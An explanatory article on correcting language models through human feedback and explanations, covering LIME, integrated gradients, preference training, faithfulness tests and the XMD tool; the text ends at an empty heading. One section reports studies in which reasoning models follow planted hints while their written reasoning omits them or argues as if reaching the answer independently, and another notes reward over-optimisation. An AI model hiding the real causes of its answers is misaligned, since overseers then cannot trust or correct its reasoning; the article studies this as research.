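# Steering language models with structured human feedback and explanation-based correction

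## How people correct a language model: the basic loop

Structured human feedback on a language model includes more than a rating of good or bad. A person might strike out a word that wrongly influenced the model, mark the passage where an answer went wrong, or write a comment on what to change. In explanation-based correction, the person first sees an explanation, meaning any account of why the model gave its output, and responds to it. Developers then use the response to change the model. The practice began with small programs that sorted e-mail and now extends to models that write text.

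A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to words in context. Most current models give a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To write, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers set during training. Large models have billions of them. In training, software compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next in an existing document and computes a loss, a number that grows with the error. It then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The formula for the loss is called the training objective.

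Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller set of examples that developers choose for a purpose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives two models the same opening words, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had only the general training, gives the right name but then rambles through governors, treaties and calendar facts. Tülu 3 405B, which its developers fine-tuned from that base, answers in two sentences.

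Developers can also turn a language model into a classifier, a program that picks from a fixed list of labels. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, did this with BERT, an earlier language model trained to fill in blanked-out words. They fed BERT's internal summary of a text into an added layer with two outputs, hate and non-hate, and fine-tuned the result on labeled posts. A classifier makes one decision per text, and a person can usually tell whether it was right. A model that writes a 300-word answer makes several hundred small decisions, and many different answers would be acceptable, so the person correcting it also has to find which decision to correct.

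A classifier can score well while relying on a spurious correlation, which is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not a reason for it. *XMD* (Lee, Kadakia and colleagues, 2022) shows an example in a BERT classifier for hate speech, where the word "muslims" counted towards the label "hate". Hate speech is rare, so researchers gather posts from places where it is common, and there the names of religious and ethnic groups often appear in attacks on them. A model trained on these posts can then lower its loss by treating the name itself as evidence of hate. To measure this effect, Kennedy and colleagues trained BERT on posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech, and ran it on 12,500 New York Times articles that mentioned such groups. On average, it labelled about 22% of the articles as hate speech.

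### Explain, collect feedback, update

*Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021), a survey of 15 studies, describes correction as a loop of three steps. Software produces explanations and shows them to people. They inspect the explanations and respond, perhaps by removing "muslims" from the words that counted towards "hate". Their response is then used to change the model. The loop can run once or many times. Because the explanations change after each update, repeating the loop may reveal smaller faults once the larger ones are fixed. However, fixes that each correct one prediction can together make the model worse.

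The person who inspects the explanations is the feedback provider. The developer trains the model and decides what the provider sees and how each response changes the model. One person often fills both roles, especially while a team is still testing its own model. But developers building a classifier for medical records have to ask doctors, because they don't know the medicine themselves, and developers of an e-mail program can ask its users. When different people fill the two roles, neither knows everything the other does. A doctor who strikes out a word may want it deleted only from that record, while the developer's code deletes it from every record.

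Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni sort the updates into three types. The most direct is to change the parameters themselves. In *Fixing the Program My Computer Learned*, Kulesza, Wong and colleagues (2009) built an e-mail sorter that used a bar to show how strongly each word counted towards a folder. When a user dragged a bar, the parameter changed and the program re-sorted the inbox at once. This worked because the sorter used naive Bayes, a simple method that keeps one probability for each word in each folder and multiplies them together. A single parameter in a large neural network has no such clear meaning.

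A developer can instead change the training data, for example by correcting a wrong label, deleting misleading words or adding examples that break the false pattern. This works with any model, however opaque, but the model must then be retrained.

The remaining route is to change the training objective. Kennedy and colleagues added a penalty to the loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + α × (sum of the squared word scores of group names)

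A word score measures how much one input word contributed to a prediction. Here it is the average shift in the balance between hate and non-hate when software blanks out the word in varied surroundings. Training penalizes the names' scores for moving away from zero, and the setting α controls the strength of that penalty. The model therefore has to rely on evidence in the rest of the sentence.

The same experiments allow a rough comparison between deleting words and using a penalty. Deleting 25 group names from all the texts raised accuracy on the news articles from 78% to 90% but lowered the F1 score on Gab posts from 68 to 63. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts the classifier catches. With the stronger of two penalties, accuracy on the articles also reached 90%, and F1 fell only to 67. The larger drop from deletion makes sense because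 a classifier that never sees a group's name has trouble telling whom a post attacks. However, the difference in F1 is about as large as the spread between training runs, so it is only a hint that the penalty works better. In 2021 Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni knew of no study that had tested which update technique suits which task or model.

### Three rounds on a newsgroup classifier

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, ran the whole loop with people who had no background in machine learning. They used a support vector machine, an older method than the language model, to distinguish posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in a well-known collection of newsgroup messages. Its only input was which words a text contained. It correctly classified 94.0% of posts held back from training, but only 57.3% of 1,638 web pages about the same two subjects, where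 random guessing would give 50%.

Message headers were part of the problem. The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The researchers revealed such words with LIME, a method they introduced in the same paper. LIME deletes random words from a document, runs the classifier on each altered copy and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more influence to copies closer to the original. Each word's weight in that sum is its score.

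Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, each saw ten documents with ten scored words in each and marked the words to remove. The researchers took the data route, deleting those words from the training data and retraining. Ten workers produced ten classifiers in the first round. Five new workers then inspected each classifier, producing 50 more, and a third round produced 250. None of the workers saw the web pages or knew that they existed.

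Average accuracy on the web pages rose over the rounds. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes, so producing one finished classifier took just under 11 minutes of work, split among three people, and involved deleting about 200 words. Of those words, 174 had been picked by at least half of the workers. Workers did better when software chose documents that together covered many influential words than when it chose documents at random.

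A version that the researchers had cleaned by hand for a related experiment scored 69.0% on the web pages, up from 57.3%, but 88.6% on the newsgroup posts, down from 94.0%. The ordinary test, on newsgroup posts alone, is a poor guide here because it favors the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

However, stripping headers and names would have removed much of this fault. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report the criticism that experiments of this kind often use faults that simple text cleaning would fix. Ribeiro and colleagues also had no control group of workers who chose words without seeing any scores, so their result shows that laypeople can repair such a classifier quickly, but not how much the explanations helped.

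### From e-mail folders to written answers

In a 2009 study, 11 pairs of students spent 40 minutes sorting and correcting e-mails from the archive of the energy company Enron. They ran into an average of 29 obstacles per session, and the most common kind, 41% of the total, was not knowing which word or message to change. *Explanatory Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010) named the approach, in which the program explains its prediction to the user and the user explains the correction back.

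Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) compared explanatory debugging with plain labelling in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*. They gave 77 people half an hour to improve a program that sorted messages into hockey and baseball. Forty could see which words affected the sorting and could add, remove or reweight words, as well as label messages. The other 37 could only label. The group with word controls finished with an average F1 of 0.85 (on a scale from 0 to 1) after labelling 47 messages each, while the label-only group finished with 0.77 after labelling 182 each.

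Those scores come from classifiers that used a short list of words. When the researchers let the classifiers use every word in the labelled messages, the order reversed, and people who only labelled scored 0.94 while those with word controls scored 0.87. Feedback on words helped more per action, but a large enough number of simple labels still produced better results. Anyone planning a correction today faces much the same choice between detailed feedback and a larger number of labels.

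Most of the 15 studies in the 2021 survey dealt with classifiers, and only two corrected pre-trained language models such as BERT. In 2022, XMD put the loop into a point-and-click tool for language-model classifiers. By then, developers of models that write text were settling on a much simpler kind of feedback.

### Preference training and what a verdict leaves out

A written answer has no single correct label, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used such judgements to train OpenAI's InstructGPT models. They hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts for the first round of fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked the model's own responses to prompts from a set of 33,000. Each ranking can be split into preference pairs, in which two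 responses to the same prompt are compared and one is marked as better.

The pairs train a reward model, a model that scores responses and so stands in for human judgement. The usual recipe, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) sets it out, assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

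P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two responses have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices people made.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The language model writes responses to a further set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become likelier. Without some restraint this goes wrong, because the reward model is only an imitation of human judgement and is least reliable on text unlike anything the contractors compared. Past a certain point the score keeps rising while true quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. Developers therefore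 subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and training maximises

score − β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model)

If a response has become ten times as probable as it was at the start, it loses 2.3β points. A large β keeps the model close to its starting point. Averaged over the model's own responses, the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as part of the method. The procedure worked well for Ouyang and colleagues, whose contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion.

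Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. For any scoring rule, the model that maximises the penalised score multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(score/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging this gives the score of a response as β × log(new probability / starting probability), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Developers can put the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and fine-tune the language model directly on the pairs. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model, without the model having to write new responses. DPO may perform worse, however. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*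 cites studies in which the reward-model method did better once researchers had tuned its settings properly.

Lambert describes three kinds of fine-tuning in current use: training on example answers, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks where software can check the result. He credits preference training mainly with teaching style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

A preference pair records which of two responses a reviewer preferred. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, call this the "maximal compression" of feedback. In their example, a reviewer prefers response A to B because A handles an edge case, but the pair records only the ranking. A may also be longer, politer and better laid out, and the pair doesn't show which quality the reviewer cared about. The reviewer also can't use the pair to point out a wrong sentence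 in A or describe an answer that would be better than both.

Tayal and colleagues think the loss is increasingly worth accepting because language models can now supply such verdicts in bulk. Accidental differences between responses should also partly cancel out across many thousands of pairs, but some differences are systematic. If reviewers tend to favour answers that happen to be longer, the reward model can learn to score length, and Lambert lists length bias as a known problem with this kind of training. The reward model would then rely on length as the hate-speech classifier relied on the word "muslims", and more verdicts from the same reviewers would only strengthen that reliance.

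## Choosing what to show people and what to ask them

A developer who wants more than a yes-or-no judgment has to decide which explanation to show people and what kind of answer to ask for. These choices depend on each other. If people see a list of scored words, they can say which ones shouldn't count, but if they see only the output, they can do little more than approve or reject it.

### One prediction or the whole model

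A local explanation covers a single prediction, for example by scoring each word in one post, while a global explanation covers the whole model, such as by listing the words that count most towards "hate" across all posts.

Most of the studies that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni surveyed used local explanations. When a model is complex, a readable global explanation has to leave out a lot of detail, so people miss smaller faults. FIND, which showed people only global explanations, worked well against gender bias in an abusive-language detector. It worked less well on a subtler fault, in which a product-review classifier had to handle a different type of product.

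Local explanations are laborious to use because somebody has to read them one at a time, so the developer has to decide which predictions are worth explaining. Some teams showed only predictions that the model got wrong, and others used software to pick the most informative examples. A developer could also explain a group of predictions at once, such as every harmless post that a classifier flagged as hateful. In 2021 Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni knew of no correction study that had tried this. It seems worth trying, since one false pattern usually causes many similar errors.

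### Words, training examples and prose

Correction studies usually show people word scores, although developers can also show features that a sparse autoencoder (a second network) finds in a model's internal activity. People can read word scores quickly and give feedback on each word. But the scores don't show how words work together, so they may never reveal a fault in grammar or logic.

Another option is to show the training examples that most influenced a prediction. Influence functions identify these examples by estimating how the prediction would have changed if a given example had been missing from the training data. Showing examples is useful when labels are wrong, because the person can look at the example and correct its label. But in one experiment that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe, people understood rules and keywords more easily than similar examples from the training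 data.

Language models can also explain themselves in prose, either by writing out their reasoning before they answer or by justifying the answer afterwards. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of software that identifies fake reviews, participants compared highlighted words with explanations written by a language model and rated the written explanations higher on all six qualities in the questionnaire. The averages were highest for satisfaction (1.33) and understandability (1.31), where 0 meant "about the same". These ratings don't show that the written explanations were true, and correcting a reason the model never used is unlikely to fix anything.

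### How integrated gradients scores a word

Many tools compute word scores from gradients, the rates at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. Suppose a program's hate score equals the strength of an insult up to 1, and stays at 1 for anything stronger. For an insult of strength 2, the gradient is zero because making the insult slightly stronger changes nothing. A method that used only this gradient would give the insult a score of zero, even though the insult is the whole reason for the prediction.

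Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients to solve this problem. The method starts from a neutral baseline b, moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and averages the gradients along the way:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

F is the model's output, and ∂F/∂xᵢ is its gradient with respect to xᵢ. α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so the integral is the average gradient between the two.

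With a baseline of 0, the insult's strength rises gradually from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half of that path and 0 over the second half, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is exactly how much the insult raised the output.

Software can't usually compute the integral exactly, so it averages the gradient at evenly spaced points. With five points (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0), the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the score is 0.8. You can check the approximation error because the scores of all inputs should add up to the difference between the output at x and the output at b. Here that difference is 1, so five points are too few. With 101 points, the score is 0.99. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total to within 5% of the difference.

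A language model receives each word as a list of numbers, called its embedding. The software applies the formula to each number and adds the results to get the word's score. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an embedding of all zeros as the baseline for text. Other developers use the embedding of a placeholder, such as the one that replaces hidden words during BERT's training.

Scores that add up correctly can still mislead. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, which have baselines of 0 and actual values of 1 and 3. The input that ends at 1 is the smaller all along the path from the baseline, so it gets the full score of 1 and the other gets 0. But setting either input back to 0 would reduce the output to 0. Another method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could be switched on, gives each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between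 these answers somewhat subjective. The choice matters for correction because a person who sees a score of 0 will leave that word alone.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

A faithful explanation identifies what the output depended on, but different explanation methods often give different results. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) applied four common methods to the same sentence and BERT classifier. The word "eastwood" got the highest score from one method, the lowest from two others and a middling score from integrated gradients.

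The most obvious way to test an explanation that scores words by importance is to delete the highest-scoring words and see how far the prediction falls. If deleting the top five words changes the prediction no more than deleting five random ones, the scores are probably wrong. But a sentence with missing words looks unlike anything in the training data, and the prediction may fall for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experimental test that separated a bad explanation from a badly behaved model or from the effects of altering the input.

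Bastings and colleagues avoided this problem by creating the fault themselves. They inserted made-up tokens into copies of real texts and set each copy's label according to the tokens. Classifiers trained on both the original texts and the copies labelled new texts containing the tokens almost perfectly, while classifiers trained only on the originals got 50%, the rate of random guessing. The predictions therefore had to depend on the inserted tokens, and a faithful explanation method should rank those tokens highest.

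The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method put there. A single token determined the label in the short texts, while two tokens together determined it in the long film reviews. An LSTM is an older type of network.

| Method | BERT, short texts, one token | BERT, long reviews, two tokens | LSTM, short texts, one token | LSTM, long reviews, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
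| LIME with 3,000 altered copies | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder baseline | 0.71 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

For BERT, the baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend did worst, and the crude method of measuring the gradient's size did best. For the LSTM, integrated gradients did as well as any other method. A gradient's size has no sign, so it can show that "muslims" mattered but not whether the word counted towards "hate" or against it, which the person correcting the model needs to know.

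I wouldn't assume this ranking holds for another model, because the results come from one training run per model and real faults can be more complicated than a made-up token. But a developer can reuse the test by planting a token that resembles the suspected fault, retraining once and checking which method finds it before showing scores to anybody.

### Can people find a flaw that nobody mentioned?

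A faithful explanation is only useful if people notice the problems it reveals. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants judged image classifiers that sorted dogs by breed. Some were sound, and others relied on a false signal the researchers had planted in the training images.

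The researchers told one group that there might be false signals and said nothing to the other. Participants saw either the predictions alone or one of three kinds of explanation as well. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings:

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, with warning |
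|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Map of the important pixels | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, pixel maps and concept scores lowered people's rating of the flawed model from 4 to 3, so the conclusion by Adebayo and colleagues that no explanation worked without a warning is slightly too harsh. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a developer who got such ratings would probably release the model. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rated the model unfavorably. Separate measurements showed that pixel maps often highlighted a planted tag even in models that didn't rely on it, so a suspicious-looking map doesn't prove that a model is flawed.

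*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more hopefully, that some explanations may reveal unknown false patterns, and proposes a measure for comparing explanation methods on that task. A good score would mean that the explanations contain the information, but not necessarily that people can use it.

With text, the evidence is mixed. The crowd workers in the newsgroup experiment improved their classifier although nobody had told them which words were at fault. However, being asked to mark words for removal hinted that something was wrong, and a word like "Posting" plainly has nothing to do with atheism. Participants in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) had a harder job, because it isn't obvious why a word like "Chicago" might signal a fake review. When they couldn't make sense of the highlighted words, they ignored them or made up reasons unrelated to the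 model's behaviour. After a language model suggested a broader pattern behind the words, eight participants began to reason about patterns of language instead of single words. These suggestions were conjectures, so a developer would have to test them before correcting anything.

### When written reasoning leaves out the cause

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. If the steps listed everything that shaped the answer, people could correct a model by reading them. Researchers test this by planting a hint and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

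In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models (which anyone can download) 498 multiple-choice questions, first without hints and then with hints towards a wrong answer. One hint attributed that answer to a Stanford professor, and another to the model itself in an earlier conversation. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer, which shows that the hint had influenced it.

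The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, and in 82.6% when a keyword search was used, with three other language models deciding the unclear cases. By Sonnet's count, individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and their size explained little of the difference. For the professor hint, Sonnet's count was 53.9% and the keyword search's was 97.3%. The keyword search accepted any mention of a professor, while Sonnet judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The most likely explanation for the gap is that models often mention the professor and then argue as if they had reached the answer independently.

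Users often don't see the reasoning. For *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the reasoning and the visible answer separately for words related to the hint. In 55.4% of cases such words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in another 11.8% they appeared in neither. These figures are rough because a keyword search misses paraphrases, but a person who reads only the answer would miss many of the influences mentioned in the reasoning.

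A hint in the question is also easier for a model to mention than most real influences. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as the user's politics, and asked for a view on a related matter. The information was either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool that the model appeared to have called. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as e-mails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

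They then counted how often the reasoning behind answers that followed the preference stated a decision to follow it. All 15 models stated this less often when the information came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, and less often when they had to infer it. The gap between user message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models to name their sources narrowed the difference in hidden influence for seven models and widened it for four. For some of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became less open about information in the user's message. An assistant that reads someone's email gets much of its information through tools and inference, so its reasoning may be least informative in the cases where people most need it.

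Written reasoning can also make people too trusting. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked five groups of 25 high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to hard science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong. People who saw no explanation accepted 61% of the right answers and 53% of the wrong ones. Those who saw the full reasoning accepted 76% and 55%, and those who saw arguments both for and against the answer accepted 68% and 47%.

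Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their results are less clear. People judged 60.4% of answers correctly with either the full reasoning or the two-sided explanation, compared with 53.8% with no explanation. They accepted fewer wrong answers with the two-sided explanation than with the full reasoning, but the gap was eight percentage points, or about eight judgements out of 100. Since a correction is meant to catch wrong answers, the two-sided explanation is still probably the better choice.

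### What to ask for

The form of the feedback limits which updates the developer can make. The table lists the main forms.

| Form | What it tells the trainer | Who can give it | Which update it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | The right category for one input | Anyone who knows the categories | Correct or add training examples |
| Comparison | Which of two responses is better, but not why | Anyone who can judge the task | Train a reward model, or fine-tune directly on the pairs |
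| Rating | How good one response is on a fixed scale | The same people, if they use the scale in a similar way | Train a reward model to predict the rating |
| Word verdict | Which words should or shouldn't count | Laypeople for everyday subjects, experts for specialist ones | Delete the words from the data or penalise their scores; in simple models, change their weights |
| Marked passage | Where in a response the fault or merit lies | A careful reader who knows the subject | Reward or penalise that passage instead of the whole response |
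| Edit | What a better response looks like | Someone who could write a good response | Fine-tune on the edited version, or pair it with the original |
| Comment | What is wrong and perhaps how to fix it | Anyone who can put the objection into words | Have a model revise the response, then train on the revision |
| Rule | What should happen in a whole class of cases | Someone who knows the subject and the rule's exceptions | Create or relabel many examples, change word scores, or grade responses |

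A rule can affect thousands of training examples, while a label affects only one. People can therefore correct a lot with little effort by writing rules, but a bad rule does damage on the same scale. Rules are also harder to write. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe a study of hate-speech detection in which people wrote rules of roughly this form: if the word "dumb" comes directly before a hateful word, raise the scores of both words and of the two together. To write this, a person has to understand what a word score is and think about combinations of words, which most crowd workers couldn't do without training.

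### Ratings and rankings can disagree

Ratings seem more informative than comparisons because they show how far apart two responses are. A reward model trained on ratings learns to predict each rating, with squared error as its loss, while one trained on comparisons uses the Bradley–Terry formula. For example, if a person's rating is 0.5 after conversion to a scale from 0 to 1 and the model predicts 0.8, the squared error is 0.09.

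Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, checked whether ratings and rankings give the same answer. They took 500 pairs of responses that Alpaca-7B, a small language model, had written to the same instructions. Thirteen crowd workers rated single responses from 1 to 7, and 13 others chose the better response in each pair or called a tie. Four workers judged each item, and the researchers combined three of the four judgements. They turned the ratings into rankings, so that a 5 beats a 4 and two 5s are a tie.

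Ratings and rankings gave the same result for only 40.6% of the pairs. Given how often each produced ties and wins, they would have matched about 33% of the time by chance. In 14.2% of pairs, the ratings favoured one response and the rankings the other. In another 45%, one form produced a tie and the other a winner. Ratings produced more ties than rankings (41% against 31%), partly because people gave about 80% of the responses a score above 4.

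Some of this disagreement arises because different people filled in the two forms. Bansal and colleagues measured 62.7% agreement between one worker's rankings and the majority of three others, counting half a point whenever only one side called a tie. Under the same scoring, agreement between ratings and rankings is about 63%, so people disagreed about as much across the two forms as within one. But the comparison across forms used combined judgements, which should be steadier than a single worker's, so the form probably adds some disagreement of its own. The language model GPT-3.5-Turbo also filled in both forms, and its ratings agreed with its rankings in only 42% of 42,000 comparisons.

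The form of feedback also affected the results of training. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on rankings, both collected from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. They measured how often people preferred these picks to responses from an older OpenAI model. When people judged by ranking, the reward model trained on rankings raised that rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on rankings and 5.0 for the one trained on ratings, a difference too small to mean much. Still, a developer who uses rankings for both training and evaluation may be overstating the gain.

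Comparisons seem safer for training because they force people to notice small differences. Ratings make sense when the developer needs to know whether a response is good enough to use, which a comparison between two bad responses can't show.

### What feedback providers want and what they do well

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe several studies in which participants disliked being constantly asked for labels and wanted to say more once they had seen an explanation. When participants could write feedback freely, they asked to add or remove words, change how much a word counts, or use combinations of words. In one study, participants who could only confirm or correct labels described their feedback as inadequate.

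The extra feedback is limited because people tend to pick out the few words that surprise them most and ignore the rest. People, especially laypeople, are also bad at setting exact weights. It therefore makes sense to ask them whether a word should count and let the software set the weight. Smith-Renner and colleagues did roughly this in 2020 with a naive Bayes classifier. When a person said that a word supported a class, their program raised the word's weight for that class by 20% and lowered it by 20% for the opposite class. This worked well, although nobody has explained why 20% should be the right amount.

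Studies conflict on how giving feedback affects trust. Smith-Renner and colleagues (2020) found that people lost trust in a poor model once they saw its explanations, and regained some of it when they could give feedback. Honeycutt and colleagues (2020) found that giving feedback lowered people's trust and their estimate of the model's accuracy, whether or not the model had improved. These findings could both be right. People in the first study had just seen that the model was bad, and may have been relieved that they could do something about it. People who start out trusting a model may notice its mistakes only when asked to look for them, and so come to trust it less.

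The evidence on frustration is more consistent, though limited. Smith-Renner and colleagues found that people were most frustrated when they saw explanations but had no way to respond. Too much detail also causes problems. In one experiment, people who saw all of a model's internal workings became worse at spotting its mistakes. Participants, even those who had given no feedback, also expected the model to improve after a session. If the next update is weeks away, the developer should tell participants at the start.

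Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni conclude that developers or subject experts should give the feedback where possible, because ordinary users may lose trust in a product after seeing its faults. They also advise combining the answers of several people and letting each person check their feedback before it changes the model. Some faults only show up in daily use, though, and users are the people to ask about those.

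### Known, suspected and unknown flaws

If the developer already knows the flaw, reviewers don't need to search for it, but they can help decide which cases the correction should cover. Kennedy and colleagues, for example, could start from a list of 25 group names, but someone still has to decide whether a slur belongs on such a list. Word verdicts and rules suit a classifier, while marked passages and edits suit written answers. Word scores can help check that the update did what the developer intended, if the scoring method has passed a planted-token test on a similar model.

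The developer should test a suspected flaw before trying to correct it. They can swap the suspect word for a neutral one, or cut a long answer to the length of a short one, and see whether the output changes. The developer should tell any reviewers what the suspected flaw is, because in the dog-breed experiment only people who had been warned turned against the flawed model. Reviewers should see some examples that contain the suspected pattern and some that don't, so that the developer can see how often they raise a false alarm. A narrow question works best, such as "Should this word count towards the label?"

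When a model's flaw is unknown, it is better to start with plainly wrong outputs than with explanations. The developer can collect these outputs, preferably on data from a different source than the training data, and ask people open questions about them. Comments and marked passages suit this stage because the developer doesn't have to guess the flaw in advance. Explanations of the whole group of errors may then suggest a cause. If several people independently make the same complaint, the developer can treat it as a suspected flaw and test for it.

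## Correcting a classifier through its word scores: XMD

XMD is a free tool that lets people correct a classifier without writing code when a developer suspects that it relies on the wrong word. XMD computes the word scores, collects the user's clicks and retrains the classifier to match those clicks. Lee and colleagues released the tool in 2022 and published the final paper in 2023.

### A session with XMD

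The user first loads a trained classifier and its training data. The classifier must be in the format used by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. XMD runs the training sentences through the classifier and scores each word with a gradient-based method such as integrated gradients. Each score measures the word's contribution to the label the classifier predicted, whether or not that label was correct.

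The user can then inspect sentences one at a time. Each appears twice, once with its true label and once with the predicted label and the influential words highlighted. Clicking a word opens a menu in which "add" means the word should count, "remove" means it shouldn't, and "reset" cancels an earlier choice. In the paper's example, the classifier correctly labels the sentence "All muslims are terrorists and need to be deported from this country" as "hate". The accusation and the threat make the sentence hateful, not the name of the group, so the user clicks "muslims" and then "remove".

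This view leaves out sentences that the classifier got wrong. Suppose the classifier labels a friendly post as hate. The scores then measure support for "hate", so a user who clicked "add" on a friendly word would train the classifier to treat that word as evidence of hate.

XMD also has a view of the whole task, which ranks words by their average score across all the sentences that contain them. Clicking a word shows those sentences. In this view, "remove" applies to the word in every sentence, because a word that should support neither label is irrelevant whether the prediction was right or wrong. "Add" applies only in sentences where the prediction was correct.

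XMD retrains the classifier only when the user ends the session, so the scores on the screen don't change after each click, although Lee and colleagues describe the update as happening in real time. After retraining, the user can download the new classifier.

### How a click changes the classifier

XMD retrains the classifier to minimise the sum of two losses:

total loss = task loss + explanation loss

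The task loss is the standard classification loss, which is high when the classifier gives the true label a low probability. The explanation loss grows with the distance between the word scores and their targets. A "remove" click sets a word's target to 0 and an "add" click sets it to 1. Words that nobody clicked keep their current scores as targets. Explanation regularisation means training with this kind of penalty.

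XMD offers two versions of the explanation loss. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, an evaluation by an overlapping team, define them as follows for a sentence of n words:

squared loss = (1/n) × sum of (score − target)²

absolute loss = (1/n) × sum of |score − target|

In the example, "muslims" has a score of 0.75 and its target becomes 0. The other 11 words already match their targets, so they add nothing to the loss at first. The squared loss is 0.75² / 12, or about 0.047, and the absolute loss is 0.75 / 12, or about 0.063.

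The squared and absolute losses affect the score differently during retraining. At 0.75, lowering the score slightly reduces the squared loss at a rate of 0.125 (2 × 0.75 / 12) and the absolute loss at a rate of 0.083 (1/12). At 0.1, the rate is only 0.017 for the squared loss but still 0.083 for the absolute loss. The squared loss therefore acts mainly on high scores and may leave a small remainder, while the absolute loss has the same effect until the score reaches its target.

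The sentence is still labeled "hate", so the classifier now has to rely on words like "terrorists" and "deported". However, the targets for those words are their old scores, so the penalty also discourages increases in their scores. The correction should help with other sentences, such as one about the big difference between Muslims and terrorists, which the same classifier wrongly labeled "hate". That prediction may change if "muslims" counts for less, although "terrorists" still counts towards "hate".

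What a target of 0 means depends on how the software scales the scores. Joshi and colleagues multiply each raw score by 100 and pass it through a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

scaled score = 1 / (1 + e^(−100 × raw score))

A word with no influence has a raw score of 0 and a scaled score of 0.5. On this scale, a target of 0 would mean that the word counts strongly against the predicted label. Lee and colleagues don't describe their scaling, though the scores in their example all lie between 0.38 and 0.95. If XMD uses the same function, removing "muslims" would train the classifier to treat the word as a sign that a post is harmless. A developer should check the scaling in the code before running a correction.

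### What happened to accuracy

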